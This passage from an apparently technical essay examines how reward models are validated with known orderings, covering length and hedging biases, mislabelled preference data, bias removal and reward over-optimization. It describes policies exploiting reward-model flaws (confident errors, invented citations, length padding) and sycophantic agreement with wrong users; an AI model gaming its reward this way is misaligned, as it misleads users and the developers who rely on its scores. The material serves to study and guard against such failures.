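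One model, RLHFlow-PRM, seemed barely affected by padding, giving higher scores to only 1.9% of padded solutions, but its scores had a correlation of just 0.10 with correctness to begin with. Much like a judge with high *S* and low *R*, it had little ability to judge correctness that padding could reduce.

The results for reordering are less reliable than those for padding. Three people checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and found that reordering had broken the reasoning in 11.3% of cases, compared with 3.6% for padding. The researchers removed the solutions they had identified as invalid, but people had not checked those outside the sample, so a change in a reward model's score may sometimes have been correct.

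### Controls for any ordering

Controlled edits work best for short texts with faults that someone can insert. They are harder to make for a research plan whose main weakness is a dull question, so developers will still need orderings based on effort or expertise. But they can check how much each of those orderings depends on surface features of the text.

The simplest control is to match the lengths of the two answers. Developers should match each pair as closely as they can, and make the better answer the longer one in about half of the pairs. Matching only the average lengths is not enough. Suppose the better answer is 10 words shorter in 60% of pairs and 15 words longer in the other 40%. The averages are identical, yet always choosing the shorter answer picks the better one 60% of the time.

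Anyone validating a reward model should also check each part of the test set separately. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents, reports no significant overall difference in length between better and worse answers. But in one subset the worse answers were 14% longer on average, and in another the better ones were 18% longer. A reward model could do well on one subset and badly on the other because of length, even though the effect mostly cancels out overall.

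Matching on length doesn't control for formatting or vocabulary, so a second control is to train a surface-only program like those of Chen and colleagues and report its accuracy next to the reward model's. The comparison shows how much of a good result surface features could explain. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the program gets 62 right and the reward model gets 90 right. Even if all 10 of the reward model's errors fell among the 38 pairs the program got wrong, it would still be right on 28 of them, or 74%. A reward model that got 65 pairs right overall might be right on as few as 3 of the 38. Reporting the reward model's accuracy on those 38 pairs directly is better still.

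A weak program can miss clues that a large reward model would find, so low accuracy doesn't prove that an ordering is free of them. High accuracy doesn't prove that the ordering is flawed either. Experts may write longer plans because good plans need more detail.

The third control deals with this by adding a second ordering in which the surface trend is reversed. *RM-Bench* uses this approach. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, usually by the same language model, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons. The right response has the more elaborate style in three, the wrong response does in another three, and the styles match in the rest.

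In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

The highest-ranked reward model in that 2024 study, a version of Skywork, was right in 89.0% of comparisons when style favoured the right response, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when style favoured the wrong one. Newer reward models may do better, but the figures show how a pair of opposed orderings can separate the two influences. The odds of a correct ranking were about 8.1 to 1 with style in its favour and 0.87 to 1 with style against it. Suppose that being right multiplies a response's odds of winning by *c*, and having the more elaborate style multiplies them by *s*. Then

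*c* × *s* = 8.1 and *c* / *s* = 0.87

which gives *c* = 2.7 and *s* = 3.0. For this reward model, an elaborate style was worth slightly more than being right. The calculation also predicts 73% accuracy when the styles match, close to the 74.7% that Liu and colleagues observed.

The same approach works for an ordering by expertise. If experts usually write longer plans than novices, a developer can collect a second set in which experts can write at most 300 words and novices must write at least 600. A reward model that measures quality should favour the experts' plans in both sets, though perhaps less often in the second, where the limit may force the experts to leave out useful detail. One that rewards length will do well on the first set and badly on the second.

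Reversing the length may leave other surface clues unchanged, such as experts' use of more technical vocabulary. The developer can test for this by training the surface-only program on the first set and running it on the second. If it still picks the expert's plan more than half the time, the two sets share some surface clue.

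## When the order comes out reversed, what is at fault?

A reward model that responds to length or phrasing can match an ordering for the wrong reason. If the better answers happen to lack the features it rewards, the same bias can reverse the order, producing an inversion rate above 50%. The fault may also lie in one of the several assumptions behind the expected order. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when a prediction fails, "any link in the chain may be wrong".

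There are four main explanations:

- The reward model scores something other than quality.
- The assumed ordering is wrong, so the items ranked lower are often better.
- Quality has more than one reasonable definition, and the ordering and the reward model follow different ones.
- The pairs came out that way by chance.

The developer should first rule out plain mistakes, such as a reversed sign or software that cuts off long reports before their conclusions. After that, the developer may be tempted to choose the most convenient explanation. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test developer who privately concludes that if the test disagrees with the theory, "so much the worse for the theory". They say this leads to delusion unless the test developer goes on to do research with a better theory. A developer who drops every ordering that the reward model fails makes the same mistake.

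### A constructed example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer who wants a reward model for research reports has a language model write two reports on each of 200 questions, one at a high effort setting and one at a low setting. The developer expects the high-effort reports to be better, but the reward model scores the high-effort report lower for 124 of the 200 questions, an inversion rate of 62%.

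The developer starts with chance because it is easy to check. A model that scored at random would invert about 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 124 is 3.4 standard deviations higher, which would happen less than once in a thousand tries. Chance would be a better explanation if the developer had tried many orderings and noticed only the strangest result. If a reward model guesses on 20 independent orderings, the probability that at least one looks significantly reversed at the usual 5% level is about 40%.

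Next, three raters compare a sample of 60 inverted pairs and 40 that came out as expected, without knowing which report took more effort or how the reward model scored either one. Raters say which report's conclusions are better supported, since this is the quality the developer wants to measure. The majority choose the high-effort report in 45 of the 60 inverted pairs and 34 of the other 40. If the sample is typical, the ordering holds for about 79% of all the pairs, so a perfect reward model would invert about 21% of them. Errors in the ordering therefore can't explain the 62% inversion rate.

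The raters also say which report they would rather receive, and they nearly always choose the one they found better supported. If they had found the high-effort reports better supported but preferred the others, the developer would have had to decide whether the reward model should measure support or preference.

The developer then tries a different kind of ordering, which ranks 100 sound reports above copies with an error in a key calculation. The reward model scores the copy higher in only 12% of these pairs, so it can detect at least some worse reports. The reversal probably comes from something that differs between high- and low-effort reports but not between a report and its copy.

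The high-effort reports are longer, have more headings and contain more hedges, such as "the evidence is mixed". The developer changes one of these features at a time and scores all 200 pairs again. Editing only the inverted pairs would be misleading, because any edit that shifted scores at random would correct the order of some of them.

| Edit | Inversion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Clauses reordered, same meaning | 61% |
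| Headings removed from both reports | 60% |
| Lengths equalized | 57% |
| Extra hedges removed from the high-effort report | 24% |
| Matching hedges added to the low-effort report | 27% |

Only the hedges make much difference. Removing them raises the scores of the high-effort reports enough to restore the expected order, even though it should, if anything, make those reports worse, because some claims then go beyond the evidence. Adding hedges to the low-effort reports works nearly as well, so the result isn't a side effect of deleting words, and the reward model was penalizing stated uncertainty.

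Real reward models do this too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some responses. When only the correct answer had this hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

The five reward models were judged against a known ordering of four kinds of answer, from best to worst: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong. A hedge should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. The ordering suits questions with settled answers, but in a report on a disputed subject, a correct claim may need a hedge.

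### When the ordering is wrong

Raters mostly confirmed the ordering in the constructed example, but they would often reject it if the reward model were good. Suppose the ordering is right for 80% of pairs and the reward model for 90%, with independent errors. The model will wrongly invert 8% of all pairs and rightly invert 18%, so the ordering is at fault in 69% of the inversions.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found signs of this in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of 160,800 human comparisons between chatbot responses. They scored the pairs with a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, before and after training it on them. The inversion rate fell from 43% to 26%. The model inverted 18% of the pairs both times and another 8% only after training.

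The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label each response for helpfulness and harmlessness, and inferred from the labels which response it favoured. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of those it inverted both times. These percentages must leave out ties, because GPT-4 Turbo couldn't separate the two responses in 73% of all pairs. The researchers also often found the two responses indistinguishable when they read pairs themselves. They conclude that ambiguous data caused part of the disagreement.

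GPT-4 Turbo may share some of the reward model's mistakes, and there was also direct evidence that the reward model was at fault. When another language model reworded a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human choices dropped from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new inversion were 13% higher when the rewording made the preferred response less positive in tone. SEAL therefore supports both explanations, but doesn't show how many of the inversions each accounts for.

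Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) later looked directly for wrong labels in the same dataset in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They tested whether seeing a similar labelled conversation made a language model find each pair's human label more or less likely, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the labels of the most unusual pairs. On the test pairs whose labels Gemini judged wrong, models trained on human preferences disagreed with the label 73% to 83% of the time. If Gemini was right, the benchmark had been counting correct rankings as errors.

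The disagreement rose to between 87% and 95% on pairs where arbitrators from three model families all rejected the label. Those labels may have been the most clearly wrong, or the language models may share a preference that the human labellers did not.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of the labels are wrong in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 39% of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong, a perfect reward model would invert 39% of the pairs. OpenAssistant's model inverted only 26%, so either the estimate is too high or the model had learned to reproduce some of the wrong labels.

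Some researchers use inversions to find bad labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scores public preference datasets with an independent reward model and treats pairs as possibly mislabelled when the rejected response scores higher. This is a sensible way to choose which training pairs to inspect. But a developer can't fairly test the same reward model on the cleaned pairs, just as ALMoST's filtered pairs can't fairly test the model that filtered them.

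Having people check only the inverted pairs causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose a reward model guesses at random on 100 pairs, and the expected ordering is right for 80 of them. About 50 pairs come out inverted, and accurate raters reject the ordering for 10 of those. If the developer discards these 10, the inversion rate drops from 50% to 44% (40 of 90), although the reward model hasn't changed. The developer should have raters check both inverted and non-inverted pairs, and discard pairs from both groups by the same rule.

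The raters need time and the means to check facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling a set of human-verified preferences. Language models guided by people matched the verified labels more often than people working without language models, particularly on objective tasks, where the models could look things up. A rater who only skims two research reports may, like the reward model, prefer one just because it sounds more confident.

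### When both answers are reasonable

An ordering can also fail because the question has no single right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where one rater considers several ratings correct. For example, a comment may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another. Raters usually have to pick one answer anyway, and researchers then treat the majority's pick as the truth.

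An invented example shows how this can favour the wrong judge. A hundred people rate a comment, and two LLM judges rate it a hundred times each. For each rating, they first mark each answer as reasonable or not, then must choose one. When both answers are marked reasonable, people choose "not toxic" and judge A chooses "toxic".

| Rater | Only "toxic" reasonable | Only "not toxic" reasonable | Both reasonable | Forced choice | "Toxic" reasonable |
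|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 30 | 30 | Not toxic, 60 to 40 | 70 |
| Judge A | 40 | 30 | 30 | Toxic, 70 to 30 | 70 |
| Judge B | 40 | 60 | 0 | Not toxic, 60 to 40 | 40 |

Judge B matches the people's forced choices exactly, while judge A gives the opposite verdict even though its views are the same as the people's. A moderator who removes any comment that at least half the raters could reasonably consider toxic would decide correctly with judge A and wrongly with judge B.

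Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone aren't enough to recover which answers raters considered reasonable, unless the instructions say how to choose whenever raters find more than one answer reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the researchers' method. In an earlier version of the experiments, with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked second worst by that agreement.

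However, the researchers had only people's forced choices. They simulated which other answers people would have found reasonable, varying how often someone who gave a negative answer would also have accepted a positive one. They took the range of these rates from the judges, whose rates on one fluency task ran from 0.1 to 0.53. When the simulated rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, a measure that compared the full spread of forced choices did almost as well as the researchers' own measure. The size of the problem with real raters is therefore uncertain, though the invented example shows that ordinary behaviour can produce it.

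The remedy takes little extra work. Developers can give raters a "maybe" or "tie" option and explain when to use it, or ask them to mark every answer they find reasonable. A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for about 100 items, which recovered most of the benefit in the simulations. When many raters find either choice in a pair reasonable, an inversion on that pair is weak evidence about the reward model. Developers should remove such pairs from a known ordering or use them only in a test of averages.

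### Removing a bias from inside the model

Once the developer has traced a reversal to one feature, it may be possible to remove that feature's influence without retraining. Inside a reward model, the text becomes a long list of numbers, **h**, which the final layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues collected these lists for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, **p**, that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each new text's list before scoring it:

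**h**′ = **h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**

Here **p** · **h** measures how far the text lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it.

Suppose the list has just two numbers, the first for hedging and the second for soundness, and the score is the second minus the first. A sound, hedged report with (3, 4) scores 1, while a weaker, confident one with (1, 3) scores 2. Removing the hedging direction leaves (0, 4) and (0, 3), so the scores become 4 and 3 and the sounder report ranks higher.

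The method reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. It also reduced two other biases, though the position result was less consistent:

- **Length.** An older model favoured long responses, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. In the older model, removal cut the correlation between score and length on *RewardBench 2* from 0.61 to 0.07.
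- **Position.** All the models favoured answers in certain places in a list. Removal clearly reduced this in three of the five.

Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* stayed at 70.1% after the researchers removed the hedging direction, and fell to 69.3% when they removed all three biases. They count a loss of less than five points as acceptable. That threshold is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but the actual loss was much smaller.

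The repair also worked on new prompts, but the practical gain was modest. When the models chose the best of 64 solutions to school maths problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues checked whether reward models favoured statements of high confidence on questions they could answer correctly. For one model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and only a weaker setting (α = 0.5) avoided the damage. Developers therefore can't assume a setting that works on one model will work on another.

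The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. On questions the reward models could answer correctly by themselves, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to favour correct suggestions, or causing other harm. Agreement with correct users and with mistaken ones seems to lie along much the same direction.

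A preference for particular models' writing styles was also hard to remove. The correlation between a text's score and how typical the text was of a given language model averaged only about 0.1, though some correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers argue that this preference is hard to separate from content and varies with the prompt, so no single direction captures it.

### Why a repaired model needs new orderings

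A developer could instead train the reward model on the 200 pairs of reports in the constructed example. The inversion rate on those pairs would fall whether the model learned to weigh evidence or only to reward hedges. Holding back 50 of the pairs for testing would show whether it had memorised particular reports, but wouldn't expose a preference for hedges, because the high-effort reports in those 50 pairs also contain more hedges.

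Cronbach and Meehl require "a fresh body of data" whenever researchers rescore or reinterpret a test, and the same applies if they change the theory. The new orderings should differ in kind from the one used for the repair, and at least one should be an ordering that the shortcut gets wrong. For example, the developer could add pointless hedges to well-established facts in sound reports. A model that had merely learned to reward hedges would score the altered copies above the originals.

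A test also loses value when a developer uses it repeatedly to choose between repairs, even without training on it. Suppose ten repaired models would each invert 24% of pairs in the long run. On a test of 100 pairs, their inversion rates would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points. If the models' results varied independently, the best-looking model would show a rate of about 17%, despite being no better than the others. A second set of pairs, unused until the choice is final, would give a fairer estimate of its rate.

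Errors in the training pairs can also be hard to notice after training. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half swapped, the labels contained no information about preferences, but the models still tended to order responses by length, so their scores weren't random.

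A successful repair may create a different problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that hedges add length, so the penalty discourages them.

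A multiple-choice test would have missed the damage, since accuracy on one such benchmark didn't change. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can be identical whether a repair removes a bias, moves it to another feature or makes the policy worse, even if the true quality of every response is known. Their proof keeps the reward model and the test the same and changes only the policy that training starts from. None of the 30 published works on bias repair that they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes.

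The repaired reward model therefore has to be tested on new orderings, but passing them doesn't guarantee that the repair worked. The researchers recommend also using the model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two different policies. They recommend measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the new outputs as well as their correctness. In the constructed example, the developer would have the repaired model choose between new reports, then ask raters whether its choices were better supported. The raters might find that the reports had become less confident but also longer, or more flattering to the person who asked.

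## Do inversions found beforehand predict what optimization will exploit?

If a reward model scores confident errors above hedged truths, training against it will probably produce more confident errors. An inversion shows one way a policy can raise its score while its work gets worse. But the policy may never learn to do this, and it may find flaws that none of the orderings tested. How well a check predicts the outcome depends on how over-optimization develops.

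### How the score and true quality come apart

Most later measurements build on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. Each smaller model was a proxy for the gold model, as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for people. The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

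They measured optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of outputs. For best-of-n sampling this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

Best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

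Here α is the initial benefit of optimization and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more responses than that lowers the gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it later fit an experiment with *n* up to 60,000.

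Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score reached a higher peak. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked after moving about the same distance. The policy comparison covers only two sizes of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

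Random error alone doesn't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, every 2 points gained on the proxy would bring 1 point on the gold score, which would never fall. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it well past the point where it helps. Accuracy on ordinary outputs can't reveal this error, because it appears only in answers longer than those outputs.

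Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat optimization as choosing the best of many draws from a bell curve. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses, so in their theory the data can't help a policy find anything better than the best of 2*M* draws. This limit is about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above the average response. It rises from 3.8 for 600 comparisons to 5.2 for 300,000, an increase of little more than a third for 500 times as much data.

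Progress was also slow in their experiments. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of labels. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to *M* fitted badly. A developer who doubles the number of labels can therefore optimize only slightly further before the gold score peaks. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses, so they don't show whether the rule holds in a real training run.

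### A flaw in 2% of outputs

A small average error can do great damage when outputs are selected for high scores. Suppose 2% of outputs contain a flaw, such as an invented citation, and a reward model scores these outputs above all others, while people would rank them last. The model ranks a pair incorrectly only when exactly one output has the flaw. This happens in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%, of random pairs, so the model's pairwise accuracy is about 96%, which would be an excellent result on any benchmark in use.

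In best-of-n sampling, the flawed output wins whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Outputs sampled (*n*) | Chance that the chosen output has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 256 | 99% |

A second reward model might also have 96% accuracy, but make all its mistakes between outputs of nearly equal quality. Best-of-64 would work well with that model and fail on most prompts with the first. Each model would invert about four of a hundred random pairs. If the test instead paired 20 sound answers with copies containing an invented citation, the first model would invert all 20, but the developer would have to think of testing citations.

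Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare flaw in a similar way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each, and people would find them acceptable 90% and 60% of the time. The third has a probability of 2% and is acceptable only 40% of the time, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. Training multiplies each probability by e^(*r*/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where *r* is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the policy. The best output starts out 24.5 times as likely as the rare one, so the rare one catches up if its reward is higher by λ × log 24.5, or about 3.2λ, which is a small advantage when the penalty is weak.

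Judges' errors can be just as lopsided. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten required points. It misjudged 4.7% of the points overall, but it credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Where a point was missing, the answer often had a sentence about something closely related. A policy trained against this judge could therefore raise its score by writing such sentences in place of the required points, although Zhu did not train one.

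### Does accuracy predict the results of training?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares measures of reward models with the results of using them. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 public votes between responses from 20 chatbots. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each from a single model, which makes it possible to test whether a reward model's choices get better or worse as it chooses from more responses. On a set of coding problems, many reward models' choices got worse once the number of responses passed some point.

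The researchers then had nine reward models choose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's choices. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of better and worse responses. In 12,190 blind votes, members of the public compared the nine trained models with one another and with three models that hadn't had this training. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama model, though the differences were within the margin of error. Skywork had scored high on the first *RewardBench*, but two of these four had trained on choices by versions of it.

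Pairwise accuracy on the public votes was the best predictor of these results, with a reported correlation of 0.77 for the benchmark. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted them slightly better than its average across all categories, with correlations of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any area. These correlations are imprecise because they come from nine reward models, which gives a correlation of 0.77 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many combinations of measure and subject, and selecting the best of them inflates its correlation.

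One of the failed measures closely resembles a known-groups check. The researchers ranked the 20 chatbots by how often each reward model preferred their responses, then compared this ranking with the public's. How closely the two rankings matched had almost no relation to the results of training, probably because averages over many responses hide individual mistakes. The reward model Athene-RM-70B, for example, ranked the chatbots in nearly the public's order (a rank correlation of 0.93) but matched only 67% of individual votes. A developer who uses groups should therefore report inversions between individual outputs as well as the order of the averages.

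Malik and colleagues tested *RewardBench 2* in a similar way, by having 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The 113 models varied widely in accuracy, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with Frick and colleagues' nine strong models.

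The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well, and only a very low score was a useful warning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those with *RewardBench 2* scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, averaging around 60. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

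Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also found that accuracy predicts best-of-n results (correlation 0.75) better than reinforcement learning results (0.64). They made ten reward models by randomly reversing different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different policies. Reversing labels at random also makes the models' errors less systematic than those of real reward models, so accuracy may predict even less in practice.

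In *R-Align* (2026), two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored about the same on three reward-model benchmarks. The reward rose during training under both judges, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher *RewardBench* score did not always lead to a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

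### Why does accuracy fall short?

Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives a policy's likely outputs nearly equal scores, training will be slow, however accurate the ranking. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it about tenfold. A reward model that scores terrible answers well below decent ones, but gives decent answers nearly equal scores, could get every known ordering right and still do little to improve a policy that already writes decent answers. A weaker policy might learn quickly from the same reward model. Razin and colleagues conclude that developers can't judge a reward model without considering the policy it will train.

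Low variance makes training slow rather than harmful, so it is a different problem from over-optimization. But it means a low inversion rate doesn't guarantee good training results, even if there is no flaw to exploit.

Another reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some ranking errors do no harm in training and a few help. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually correlated better with training results, though the correlation could still be weak.

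Some measures fail even in best-of-n sampling, where accuracy generally predicts best. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But picking the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement a perfect judge would have achieved over random choice. Much of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses overall. This doesn't help a developer choose among responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs.

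Many of those ties came from the scoring format. In a separate test with two responses to each prompt, asking GPT-5 which was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Some pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflates both figures. Landesberg also found that direct comparison did not always help with four responses. A known ordering avoids the first problem if every prompt has an answer at every level, but it will miss the second unless the developer counts ties.

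### Forecasting which features will grow

A check before training would be most useful if it could predict what a policy will do more of. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, come closest to testing this. They retrained a reward model in eight ways to put more or less value on features such as headers, list markers and closing summaries, and made a control version that left the values unchanged. They then trained each of six starting policies with each of the nine reward models for 200 steps of reinforcement learning, for 54 runs in total.

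Before any run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored them with every reward model. Their forecast for a feature, such as the number of headers, is

change in feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, change in reward)

where the covariance compares responses to the same prompt and κ reflects how far training will go. Headers should become more common if the responses with more headers are also those whose scores rise most under the altered reward model. If every response has the same number of headers, the covariance is zero and training has nothing to select, however much the reward model likes headers. An inversion may therefore do little harm, at least early in training, if the policy's outputs don't vary in the feature behind it.

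The forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes where it was consistent across the starting policies. It also explained 82% of the variation in the size of changes in headers, list markers and length.

Wang and colleagues also tried a second forecast that resembles a known-ordering check. They deleted a feature from a response, kept everything else and recorded how far the score fell. They then combined these effects with how often features occur together in the policy's responses. This forecast also got all 20 directions right, but it explained only 50% of the variation in size. Nearly all of the shortfall was in length, where it explained 7%, compared with 84% for the first forecast. Longer responses also gained reward when the reward model valued headers more, and deleting headers doesn't capture this. So a test that changes one feature at a time can show the direction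 in which a policy will change, but miss other features that will also increase.

Harm was harder to predict. The researchers measured it as the gap between the original reward model's score and the average score from two stronger reward models. They used the same method to predict how six of the altered reward models would rank by how much each widened or narrowed the gap. The predicted ranking closely matched the actual one after 20 to 30 steps (a correlation of 0.94), but by the last 40 steps the actual ranking had almost reversed (−0.77). For three real upgrades of the reward model, the predicted order held throughout. The reversal seems to occur when a policy moves far from its starting point, which happened most after the researchers lowered the value of headers.

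The experiment also provides the least evidence about the worst failures. Under two of the eight altered reward models, responses grew so long that 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit. As planned, Wang and colleagues left these two models out of the main analysis. All the runs used a single small policy, and other reward models, rather than people, judged true quality.

No study appears to have measured a reward model's inversions on known orderings, then optimized policies against that model and checked whether the inversions predicted what the policies exploited. The nearest results come from studies of other questions. Liang and colleagues' robots learned fastest with the reward model that best ranked failed, suboptimal and successful runs, but the experiment didn't measure exploitation. Knox and colleagues showed that published driving rewards ranked a crash above staying parked,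 but they compared calculated returns rather than newly trained policies.

A direct test would need perhaps 20 or more reward models, since with nine a correlation has to exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant. It should also check whether inversions improve predictions made from pairwise accuracy alone. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that inversions predict exploitation rests on the mechanism and on evidence from related measures.

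### Is a training run the only real test?

Frick and colleagues hold that, in principle, only the quality of the trained policy matters. The policy is what people will use, and every easier measure has missed something important. Of two policies trained with reward models that had equal benchmark scores, one improved and the other collapsed. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one.

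But training is slow and expensive, and its results depend on more than the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the learning algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of compute among the choices that could change the result. A short run costs less but can give misleading results. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a developer who stopped training after 30 steps would have ranked the altered reward models in nearly the wrong order.

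Somebody also has to judge the trained policy. Frick and colleagues needed more than 12,000 votes to compare nine reward models, and each result still had a margin of error of about 10 points, when the best and worst were only 44 points apart. *Open Problems* describes another difficulty, which Ziegler and colleagues had noticed with their labellers. Researchers usually use human approval both to train a reward model and to evaluate the policy, so a training run can't expose a reward model's mistake if the people judging the policy make the same one.

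A serious inversion is reason enough to repair or reject a reward model before paying for a training run. A model that does well on known orderings, like one that has been repaired, still needs to be tested by optimizing a policy against it before the developer approves it. The developer can also use known orderings to test the judges before trusting their verdict on that policy.

### Adding optimized outputs to the ordering

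A known ordering made from ordinary outputs can miss flaws in the reward model that appear only at very high scores. The developer can extend the ordering by optimizing against the reward model on a small scale and having people rank the results.

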